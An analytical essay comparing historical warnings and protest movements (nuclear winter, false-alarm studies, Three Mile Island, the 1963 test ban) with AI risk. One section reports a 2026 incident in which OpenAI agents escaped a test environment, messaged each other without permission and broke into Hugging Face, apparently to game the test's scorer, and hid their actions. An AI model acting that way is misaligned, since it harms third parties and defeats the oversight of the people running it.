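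Sagan made one related prediction that events could test. Before the Gulf War of 1991, he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming across much of Asia. Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and the sky over the Gulf went dark at midday, but too little smoke reached the upper atmosphere to affect Asia. Sagan later listed this prediction among his mistakes.

Carl Sagan's standing suffered more than that of his co-authors. Critics accused him of publicising the nuclear winter result before other scientists could examine it, and one meteorologist wrote in *Nature* that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him, though jealousy of his television fame may have been a bigger reason than the nuclear winter dispute. Toon and Turco, who appeared on television less, kept working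 on the subject for decades. The episode suggests that scientists can recover when later work revises their estimate, but that the revision looks like a retreat if they first announced the estimate to millions of people.

### How many warnings turn out to be false?

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which somebody claimed that regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They checked each case against the latest scientific reviews. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were at least 67% confident that the supposed danger was absent.

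Only four cases passed: the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return. Of the rest, 28 were real risks and 32 were still undecided. In 11 cases, no regulator had acted. Another 13 involved either another danger that the critics had overlooked or a precaution that created new risks.

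Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figures don't fully support that. They began with alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books, so four out of 88 isn't the share of all warnings that are false. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children, but Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves it out because no government withdrew the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of much environmental regulation, complained in an article on Cambridge Network that the test of confidence was subjective. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

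The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different answer when he studied 31 American health controversies from 1948 to 1971. The warnings were valid in 18 cases and not in the other 13, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. If all 11 of Hansen and Tickner's unregulated cases were false alarms, their count would be 28 real dangers to 15 false alarms, close to Mazur's. Fifteen is an upper limit, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that injured thousands of women. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at a recognised institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners, and that the amount of hype made no difference.

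Both studies deal mainly with chemicals, drugs and food, where doctors can eventually count the victims. Neither gives the odds for a disaster that could happen only once.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. In January 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. Officials saw a resemblance to the 1918 flu, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the advisory committee hardly discussed this. About 40 million people were vaccinated, the epidemic never came, and some people died of side effects. The official who had pushed hardest for the programme lost his job.

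The best field evidence on how people behave after false alarms comes from tornadoes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with a higher rate of recent false alarms. An area with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation above the average could expect 12–29% more deaths. This suggests that people stop taking shelter. But when Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked South Carolina residents about two hurricanes in 1996 that had both missed them, few said that the earlier false alarm had influenced their decision about leaving.

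An experiment published by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in 2015 suggests that giving people probabilities can partly offset the harm done by false alarms. Participants had to decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads against ice. Those who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and made somewhat worse decisions. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions, probably because a warm night doesn't look like an error when the forecast gave a 30% chance of freezing.

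People can learn how reliable weather warnings are within a season or two. They have no such record for warnings that AI might kill everyone, so they may judge them by the most similar warning they remember, which could well be Y2K.

### What Three Mile Island changed

Even a small disaster can test a warning. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. People nearby received very little radiation. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio, where the operators at first made a similar mistake, but nobody had told the staff at Three Mile Island about it.

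President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, with the power to compel testimony. In October it blamed the attitudes of managers and regulators more than the equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new reactors for about a year. It demanded better control rooms, training on simulators and emergency plans for the ten miles around every plant, and it stationed more of its inspectors at the plants.

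The electricity companies meanwhile set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives at a meeting, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, though it is unclear how much of the fall was due to INPO rather than the regulator.

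Peer pressure was not always enough on its own. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their management was to blame, and the top executives left. The industry's self-inspection worked in this case because an outside regulator could close the plant.

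The building of nuclear power stations in America began to decline before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often say ended it. Hansen and Tickner report that by late 1975 companies had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The accident had more effect on how companies ran their reactors than on how many they wanted.

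### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of their isolated computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how slowly OpenAI noticed. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July it found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

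Hugging Face published its technical findings on 29 July, and OpenAI published 37 pages on 26 August. OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at its offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Most were apparently trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting answers they had not properly earned.

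The investigators had good access to the agents' written reasoning, and they say that, except where their report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI limited their work to events between 7 and 13 July, and Forlini notes that it didn't publish the instructions it gave the agents. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that US air crash investigators have. METR's team depended on an invitation, unlike Kemeny's commission, which could summon anyone it liked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

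Other companies then admitted to similar events. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during tests. Google disclosed its three break-ins, from May, only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. In June an OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and Australia's prime minister complained that the company took too long to tell him.

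Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI said these measures were not a direct response to the incident and were made partly because of an upcoming model's hacking ability. By November it was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

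Governments have done less. OpenAI reported the incident to European regulators, but Bastians and Herbosch warn that European law may not require a company to report the next one (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On 16 November the state sued the company over inadequate safeguards and monitoring (News Made Clear, *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A court could now compel OpenAI to produce evidence that the investigators never saw.

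Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model, because each AI company would suffer for another's accident. Electricity firms shared that risk in 1979. But most of them had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing another firm how to run a plant safely, and they had a regulator that could close them down.

The incident also settles only part of the argument about AI. People in AI safety had long predicted that capable systems would find unintended ways to reach a goal, hide what they had done and get around their restrictions, and these agents did all three. Nothing in the investigation suggests that they sought power for its own sake or tried to avoid being switched off. Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI had left off safeguards it uses on its public products. But the Three Mile Island accident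 also began with a stuck valve and badly trained staff, and few people took these failures as proof that reactors were safe.

### Writing a warning that can fail

FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether the problem would be "a bump in the road" or would set off a worldwide recession. His statement was honest, but no outcome could have proved it wrong. Most warnings about AI, such as "AI agents could soon escape our control and take over the internet," have the same weakness. Amodei's warning of 12 September 2026 was better because it gave a period (six months to a year) and a condition (no better safeguards), but it lacked a probability and a definition of taking over. The table fills in the missing parts with invented numbers that illustrate the method and are not estimates.

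| Part | Vague version | Version that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Take over the internet" | AI agents, without instructions from any person, keep running on at least 10,000 computers for 14 days while their developer and the computers' owners try to remove them |
| Date | "Soon" | By 12 September 2027 |
| Probability | "Could" | 10% |
| Conditions | None | The 10% applies if no outside body can stop a risky test at the leading companies. If one can at all of them by March 2027, the figure is 3% |
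| Judges | None | Three people named in advance, at least one of whom doubts the warning |
| What would count against it | Nothing | No confirmed case by that date of agents surviving outside a developer's systems for even a day after the developer tried to stop them |

The last row matters most. Suppose the warner puts the chance of the takeover at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks the two equally likely to be right. If the date passes without a takeover, the listener's confidence in the warner should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because both thought that result likely. The deadline by itself therefore barely tests the warning. The smaller event is a much better test. If the warner puts the chance of agents surviving for a day at 60% and the sceptic puts it at 10%, a year without such a case should cut the listener's confidence from 50% to about 31%, while a single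 case should raise it to about 86%.

The conditions help to distinguish a danger that people averted from one that never existed. If outside bodies gain the power to stop tests and nothing happens, the outcome neither confirms nor refutes the 10% forecast. The warner has to write the condition down beforehand, because almost any company will have improved its safeguards a little by September 2027, and a warner who can decide afterwards whether that was enough can always excuse a failed forecast.

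Short deadlines are risky even for a good forecaster. Nine out of ten warnings given at 10% should not come true, and someone who makes ten unrelated warnings at that probability has about a 35% chance of seeing none come true. Journalists also tend to drop the probability and keep the date. In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, by accident or otherwise, unless the arms race stopped. He may have been right to worry, since the Cuban missile crisis came less than two years later, but people now quote him mainly as an example of a failed prediction.

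A named date adds urgency and lets people find out fairly soon whom to trust. But a failed prediction hurts everyone who gives similar warnings. Amodei's period ends between March and September 2027, when Congress may well be debating an AI law. If the internet is still working normally then, opponents will be able to quote him. Campaigners could reduce that risk by setting short deadlines only for smaller events that they strongly expect, and giving the chance of a catastrophe over a longer period.

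They will also have to revise their dates in public. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. They had said the timing was uncertain, and by the end of 2025 Kokotajlo thought a date around 2030 was more likely. Newspapers reported this as an expert postponing the end of the world. Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, but this is awkward to do when the old date is in the title.

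## How far the comparisons can be trusted

Drawing a lesson from history also means making a forecast, usually a vague one. For example, the argument that mass protest can restrain AI companies because it restrained nuclear governments depends on two claims, that protest did restrain those governments and that AI companies are similar enough to them for it to work again. Either claim could be wrong, and historians and former officials still disagree about the first.

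### Did protest restrain governments?

In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, the historian Wittner (2013) gives the disarmament movement much of the credit for the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, or fear of retaliation. Wittner objects that nuclear states have accepted defeat by countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. He also asks why governments would sign treaties limiting their nuclear weapons if they trusted deterrence to keep them safe.

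History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?* makes the same case with examples from two wars. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union had only just built a bomb and had no good way to deliver it. Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, thought that atomic bombs would probably work militarily but would turn the peoples of Asia against the United States. During the Vietnam War, according to McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, the government held back from using nuclear weapons because it expected a terrible public reaction at home and abroad, not because it feared Soviet or Chinese retaliation.

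This is good evidence that leaders worried about public revulsion, but weaker evidence that the movement caused that revulsion. Pictures of Hiroshima might have caused it without campaigners. Truman also held back in 1950, when the movement was weak because, by Wittner's own account, its first wave had faded as the Cold War grew worse.

Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, takes almost the opposite view. Ford, who was the US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation from 2018 to 2021, argues that American leaders signed agreements only when doing so served US security, and that they did best when they ignored the protesters. His strongest example is the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Protesters wanted the United States to keep its new missiles out of Europe. Reagan deployed them in 1983, and Ford thinks Moscow agreed to scrap its own missiles only because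 it could get rid of the American ones in return. Ford also objects that protest puts far more pressure on democracies than on dictatorships, so it can weaken one side of a rivalry without weakening the other.

Wittner gives a different account of that treaty. Before the deployment, Reagan had offered to cancel it if the Soviet Union removed all its missiles of the same type. His administration meant the offer to calm European protest, and some officials supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev eventually accepted, the administration could not easily back out. "We had to take yes for an answer," said Kenneth Adelman, who directed the US arms control agency.

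The two accounts are more compatible than either author suggests. Protest helps explain why Reagan made the offer, and the deployment helps explain why the Soviet Union took it. Ford also criticises a 1998 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who argued that protest pushed American governments into arms talks. Ford shows that officials then bargained hard for American interests, but this doesn't refute Knopf's claim about why they started talking. His stronger objection is that the talks on long-range weapons began under Johnson, a period in which even Knopf found no sizable protest against nuclear weapons.

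Cost and diplomacy mattered too. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles originally planned, which made a treaty to cut Soviet missiles more attractive to the White House. Wittner counts this as a success for the movement because Democrats in Congress were courting disarmament groups, but legislators can have other reasons to reject such a large expense. Ford credits the agreements of the late 1980s largely to Gorbachev's reforms and the easing of the Cold War. Wittner replies that Gorbachev often met disarmament campaigners and said his "new thinking" had absorbed their demands. But a Soviet leader who wanted Western goodwill had good reason to say this even if it wasn't true.

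### Measuring influence

Because officials rarely credit protesters in memoirs and interviews, Meyer proposes tracking six things a movement might affect: official nuclear doctrine, the development of new weapons, military spending, arms control, what politicians say, and popular culture. For example, an analyst might check whether the government dropped a planned weapon, or look for cuts to individual defence programmes as well as the total budget.

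Timing makes these measures hard to interpret. Higher military spending can provoke protest, so either may cause the other. A movement may also succeed by preventing something, which leaves no visible change. Popular accounts tend to leave out the slow parts. People connect the US Voting Rights Act of 1965 with the march at Selma earlier that year, but the civil rights movement had also spent nearly twenty years bringing the court cases that led to the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Likewise, the big cuts in nuclear arsenals came years after the freeze campaign.

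Meyer is right to allow time for a movement's effects to appear, but this makes his theory hard to refute. With six measures and no deadline, at least one measure will eventually move in the direction activists wanted. An analyst could guard against this by naming the measure and the deadline in advance, and checking whether the measure also moved in years without protest.

*Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney, 2024) at least includes years with little protest. Heaney took the Democratic and Republican platforms from 20 presidential elections and sorted every paragraph that mentioned nuclear weapons into pro-nuclear, anti-nuclear and neutral statements. He scored each of the 40 platforms by subtracting the anti-nuclear statements from the pro-nuclear ones and adjusting for length. He then compared the scores with the number of *New York Times* articles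 about anti-nuclear protest the year before, accounting for the president's party and the Doomsday Clock's setting.

Heaney found no link between protest coverage and party platforms when he treated the two parties alike. When he let them differ, Democratic platforms were more anti-nuclear after years of heavy coverage, while Republican ones were, if anything, more pro-nuclear. A typical rise in coverage (one standard deviation) went with a shift of about 2.5 points against nuclear weapons for Democrats and 3.5 points in favour for Republicans. These shifts are moderate, given that the standard deviation of the platform scores was 7.4. If protest caused them, it moved the parties in opposite directions.

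Protest also seemed to respond to party platforms. Coverage of protest was higher in the year after a more pro-nuclear Republican platform but lower after a more pro-nuclear Democratic one, perhaps because activists put less pressure on a party they saw as an ally. The Doomsday Clock did not predict platforms or protest.

Heaney describes these results as associations, not effects, and there are good reasons for caution. He sorted all the paragraphs himself, and nobody had yet checked whether a second reader would sort them the same way. His search would count an article in which a president "protested" about Soviet missiles, and probably many about demonstrations against nuclear power stations. The Republicans reused their 2016 platform in 2020, so it appears twice. The 1984 election may account for much of the Democratic result, because the largest wave of coverage came around the freeze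 campaign and the Democratic platform that year was the most anti-nuclear either party has ever adopted. A party's platform also does not necessarily become policy, and the Democrats lost 49 states in 1984.

### Failures that nobody studies

People who want to learn how protest works study the million who filled Central Park in 1982 rather than small marches like the one in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in August 2023. Just before the anniversary of Hiroshima, a peace group marched to a plant there that makes parts for nuclear weapons. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen people in the group's own photographs, and the government did not visibly respond.

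Studying only successful movements can be misleading. Suppose 100 groups warn about various technologies. Eighty protest in public and 20 advise officials privately, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. A historian who studies the ten successes will find that eight involved protest and may conclude that protest works better than private advice, although both succeeded equally often. Finding the mistake would require counting the 90 failures, which left few records. Mistaken warnings also tend to be forgotten. If fission had turned out to be useless, few people would remember that Szilard had urged his colleagues to keep their research secret.

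Records are also more complete for governments that opened their files, which makes it easy to overrate the influences on those governments. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified documents, all from the US government. They show what Eisenhower privately thought about world opinion, but readers have to guess at Khrushchev's thinking from what he told Americans.

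There are also very few cases. The main nuclear agreements of the Cold War involved the same two superpowers and many of the same campaigners, and each agreement affected the next, so they are closer to one long case than to several independent ones. Explanations based on deterrence, public pressure or diplomacy can therefore each be made to fit the whole record, and researchers can't observe what would have happened without the protesters.

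Hindsight then makes the result look inevitable. The Senate approved the test ban by 80 votes to 19, but Kennedy had told aides that getting it through would be "almost in the nature of a miracle", according to *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis. Burr and Montford describe how close the three powers had come to a ban in spring 1960. They had agreed on the outline of a ban on all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend temporarily. They had left the length of that suspension and the number of inspections for their leaders to settle, possibly at a summit in Paris in May. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the chance was lost. Without that incident, the powers might have agreed to a ban in 1960, and historians might now credit public pressure for it.

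### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

For the 2025 review of nuclear comparisons, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their references. To be included, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on nuclear history or theory. The 43 works that qualified deal with four kinds of problem:

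- Some look at the early years of a dangerous technology. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that even security as tight as the wartime bomb programme's would let key ideas leak to rivals, so AI developers should not put off safety work until powerful AI is almost ready.
- Others look at rivalry between states. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the idea of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that countries might not race for superintelligence if rivals could sabotage their AI projects.
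- A third group considers international institutions and agreements. Many doubt that an agency like the IAEA could keep track of software, but Baker (2023) thinks inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips.
- The newest works are about domestic safety rules. Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to prove that risks stay below a fixed limit, as nuclear regulators require.

AI is easy to copy and mostly in private hands, and critics of the comparison add that it is hard to detect and changes quickly. Their broadest objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment, while AI is a general-purpose technology that can spread through the whole economy, as electricity and computers did. Governments regulated electricity without a treaty, making rules for wiring, power stations and appliances as problems appeared. On this view, AI needs ordinary product safety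 law, which the European Union's AI Act already draws on, and regulators who know each industry.

AI's many uses are a strong objection to treating all of it like a weapon, but not to treating some of it like one. Fission also has many uses, and governments regulate hospital isotopes and warheads very differently. Comparing AI with electricity also has a weakness, because an AI system has broken into another company's computers to find out how its test would be marked, and a power station can't do anything similar.

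The nuclear comparison can also do harm by changing how leaders behave. In *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) notes that leaders who see AI as an arms race expect any country that falls behind to lose its great-power status, which gives them a reason to race harder. He still finds the nuclear record useful, particularly the Cold War practice of reducing risks through small, reciprocal steps.

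Hatz mainly argues that a comparison can help even when the two technologies are not very similar, by supplying concepts, warning against approaches that failed, and making bold proposals easier to discuss. Borrowed concepts are a real but modest benefit, because they can also direct attention to the wrong problem. Warnings from past failures require more similarity than Hatz allows. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning for AI negotiators only if China would reject a similar plan for reasons like the Soviet Union's.

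The review also has a selection problem. Hatz left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case closely or that made no recommendation for AI. These rules are sensible for collecting lessons, but they would tend to exclude anyone who looked at nuclear history and found few lessons in it, so we can't use the 43 works to judge how often the comparison is useful.

Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend using several comparisons at once and paying attention to where each one fails. From the histories of the atomic bomb, biotechnology and forensic science, they conclude that self-policing by technical experts is "never enough". In the forensic case, an American court rejected lie detector evidence in 1922, and scientists later helped to keep it out of courtrooms. But by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million lie detector tests a year.

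"Never" is a strong word for this evidence. Larson's case doesn't test self-policing, because he wanted the police to use his lie detector and didn't try to hold it back. Recombinant DNA is a poor test too, because the dangers that the biologists' rules were meant to contain turned out to be almost nonexistent. The paper's narrower claim, that voluntary limits rarely hold once a technology has left the laboratory, is easier to accept. People who never agreed to the limits can then use the technology, as employers did with the lie detector. AI has been used outside the laboratory for years, so the narrower claim applies to it.

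### A test case: did public pressure produce the 1963 treaty?

*Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a page on an educational website about the atomic age, says that public concern about fallout created enough political pressure to force negotiations. Campaigners would like this to be true, but checking it means separating three questions: why the United States wanted a ban, why it reached an agreement with the Soviet Union in 1963, and why the Senate approved the treaty.

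Most of the evidence below comes from Burr and Montford's collection. Wittner gives the officials' later statements and the reason for Kennedy's delay. The telegram comes from the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

| Evidence | For or against | How much it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| In 1954 Eisenhower complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" | For | A good deal: he said it in a private meeting |
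| Kennedy put off atmospheric tests for nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961, having heard that they would cause a serious political reaction | For | Some: he tested underground in the meantime and in the atmosphere later |
| Bundy and Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, later credited world opinion | For | Some: both were there, but "world opinion" is broader than a movement |
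| Washington proposed a ban that allowed underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963 | Against, on timing | A great deal |
| Averell Harriman, the chief US negotiator, cabled in July 1963 that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate China | Against | Some: Harriman called it a theory |
| Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s | Against | A good deal: his advisers shared the fear, especially about China |
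| France refused to sign and held 50 atmospheric tests in the Pacific | Against | Some: France was a democracy with its own protesters |

Khrushchev's change of mind is the hardest part to explain with the popular account. The Americans had already made their offer, and he had no voters to answer to. If American campaigners influenced him, it was probably through Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE. Peace and Health Blog's *From the partial test ban treaty to a nuclear weapons free world* (2023) describes how Cousins travelled between the two leaders with Kennedy's approval, eased Khrushchev's suspicions, and persuaded Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech in June 1963, which Cousins helped to write. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Cousins had influence, but as a private envoy for a president who already wanted a treaty.

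The test ban treaty's terms don't show whether leaders wanted it in order to end the alarm about fallout. Leaders with that aim would have banned tests in the atmosphere and allowed them underground, but so would leaders who couldn't agree on how to inspect underground tests. Kennedy and Khrushchev couldn't agree, because Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six inspections a year, while Khrushchev would go no higher than three. Public opinion had even worked against a limited ban in January 1959, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles rejected the idea because Washington would get the blame for abandoning a complete ban.

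Kennedy's fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons is a better rival explanation than it first appears. Some of his advisers doubted that a treaty allowing underground tests would stop anyone from getting the bomb, but they thought it was worth trying. The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who believes the treaty did slow the spread of nuclear weapons because it made testing much more expensive.

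Public pressure probably helped make American presidents want a nuclear test ban, since Eisenhower and Dulles discussed that pressure in private. It also helped in the Senate, where years of campaigning and White House lobbying had made the treaty popular, though Kennedy also had to satisfy the military chiefs. It does much less to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's quarrel with China fit the timing better.

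The lesson would apply to AI only if the conditions that helped in 1963 existed again or something else had the same effect.

| Condition in 1963 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Parents could see how the harm reached their children | True of chatbots, but losing control of AI is still mostly a forecast |
| The president wanted an agreement | Trump opposes binding limits |
| The governments that signed ran the tests themselves | Companies build the models, so governments would have to compel them |
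| Each side could detect atmospheric tests without inspectors on the other's territory | Nobody can reliably detect a training run from abroad, though counting chips might help |
| Both sides could continue their main work underground | A law that applied only at release would leave companies a similar way out |
| The rival power had its own reasons to sign | The United States and China have agreed on a hotline, but not on limits |

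An agreement with China would need nearly all of these conditions, and most are missing. An American law would need fewer, because Congress can order companies to open their records and no foreign leader has to sign. The Senate's 1963 vote on the test ban treaty is therefore a better precedent for AI campaigners than the negotiations in Moscow. But Kennedy wanted that treaty and spent the summer winning over senators, whereas campaigners in 2027 may need two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto.
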